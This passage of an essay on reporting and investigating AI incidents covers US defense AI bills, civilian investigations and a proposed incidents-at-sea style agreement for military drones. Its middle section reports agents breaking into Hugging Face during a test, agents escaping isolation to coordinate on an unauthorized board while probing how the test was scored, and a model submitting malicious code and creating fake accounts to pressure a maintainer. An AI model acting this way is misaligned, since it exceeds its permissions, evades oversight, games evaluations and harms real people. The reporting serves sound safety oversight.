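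Other members of Congress are working on the same problem. A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand (U.S. Senate, 2026) specifically addresses companies that supply the department with frontier models, and lists theft as the first type of incident. FastDemocracy's *Defense AI Reliability and Reporting Act* (2026) records another House bill, introduced on 31 August and sent to the Armed Services Committee.

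### What civilian investigators have published

Two investigations of AI incidents outside the military show how much investigators can learn when records survive. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The following month, the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Most seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

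The same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario with different instructions. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which it published in October, reports that telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often.

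A safety board can often rerun software many times after a near miss, which it cannot do with a near collision between aircraft. If an analyst had the fishing-boat picture, the exact version of the model and its settings, the analyst could vary the light or the angle and count the errors. If the model made the mistake in 2% of variations, 200 independent trials would have about a 98% chance of showing it at least once (1 − 0.98^200). The analyst could do all this inside the compartment, so secrecy need not prevent a programme from understanding its own near miss, though it may still keep the result from everyone else.

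These civilian investigations have weaknesses similar to those of military ones. The UK institute investigated its own test. METR can study only what a company lets it see, and when it assessed the pace of research at Anthropic in November, it reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Companies can evidently withhold a great deal even without classification. Still, both incident investigations named the company and described the failure within about three months, whereas the Pentagon had not published its findings on Minab after nine months.

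### An agreement between rivals

An autonomous weapon could also cause an incident between two countries, and neither country could fully understand it from its own records. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. Scharre had led the group that drafted the first version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in 2012, and Horowitz later helped oversee its revision.

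Their model was the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of their ships harassing and sometimes hitting each other. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks by pointing weapons at the other side's ships. The two navies also agreed to exchange information about collisions and other incidents through their naval attachés, and to meet regularly to review how the agreement was working. It did not limit the number of ships or weapons either side could have.

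A similar agreement for drones could set minimum distances between drones and crewed ships and require each side to give notice of dangerous tests. If a drone made a threatening approach by mistake, its owner could quickly tell the other navy that nobody had ordered it. Neither side would have to hand over software or explain how a weapon chooses targets.

Regular meetings between officers might also produce better conversations than the angry letters between Moscow and Washington after the false alarm of November 1979.

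Rivals would still have reasons to say very little. A navy that admitted its drone boats lost control when two programs sent conflicting commands would tell an enemy what to imitate. Admitting an incident might also mean a government has to pay for the damage. Some governments may also like to keep rivals unsure how their drones will react.

Verifying the explanation for an incident would be harder still. When two crewed ships collided in 1972, both crews saw it happen and each navy could question its own captain. If a drone crosses a warship's bow, only the drone's owner can read its logs. The owner could then blame a deliberate probe on "software error", and a rival that accepted this excuse once could expect the owner to use it again.

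The agreement could partly work around this problem by relying on behaviour that both sides can observe. If one navy's drones kept malfunctioning near the other's bases and hardly anywhere else, the other navy would soon stop believing its explanations. A navy also cannot honestly tell a rival about a malfunction that its own operators have not reported.
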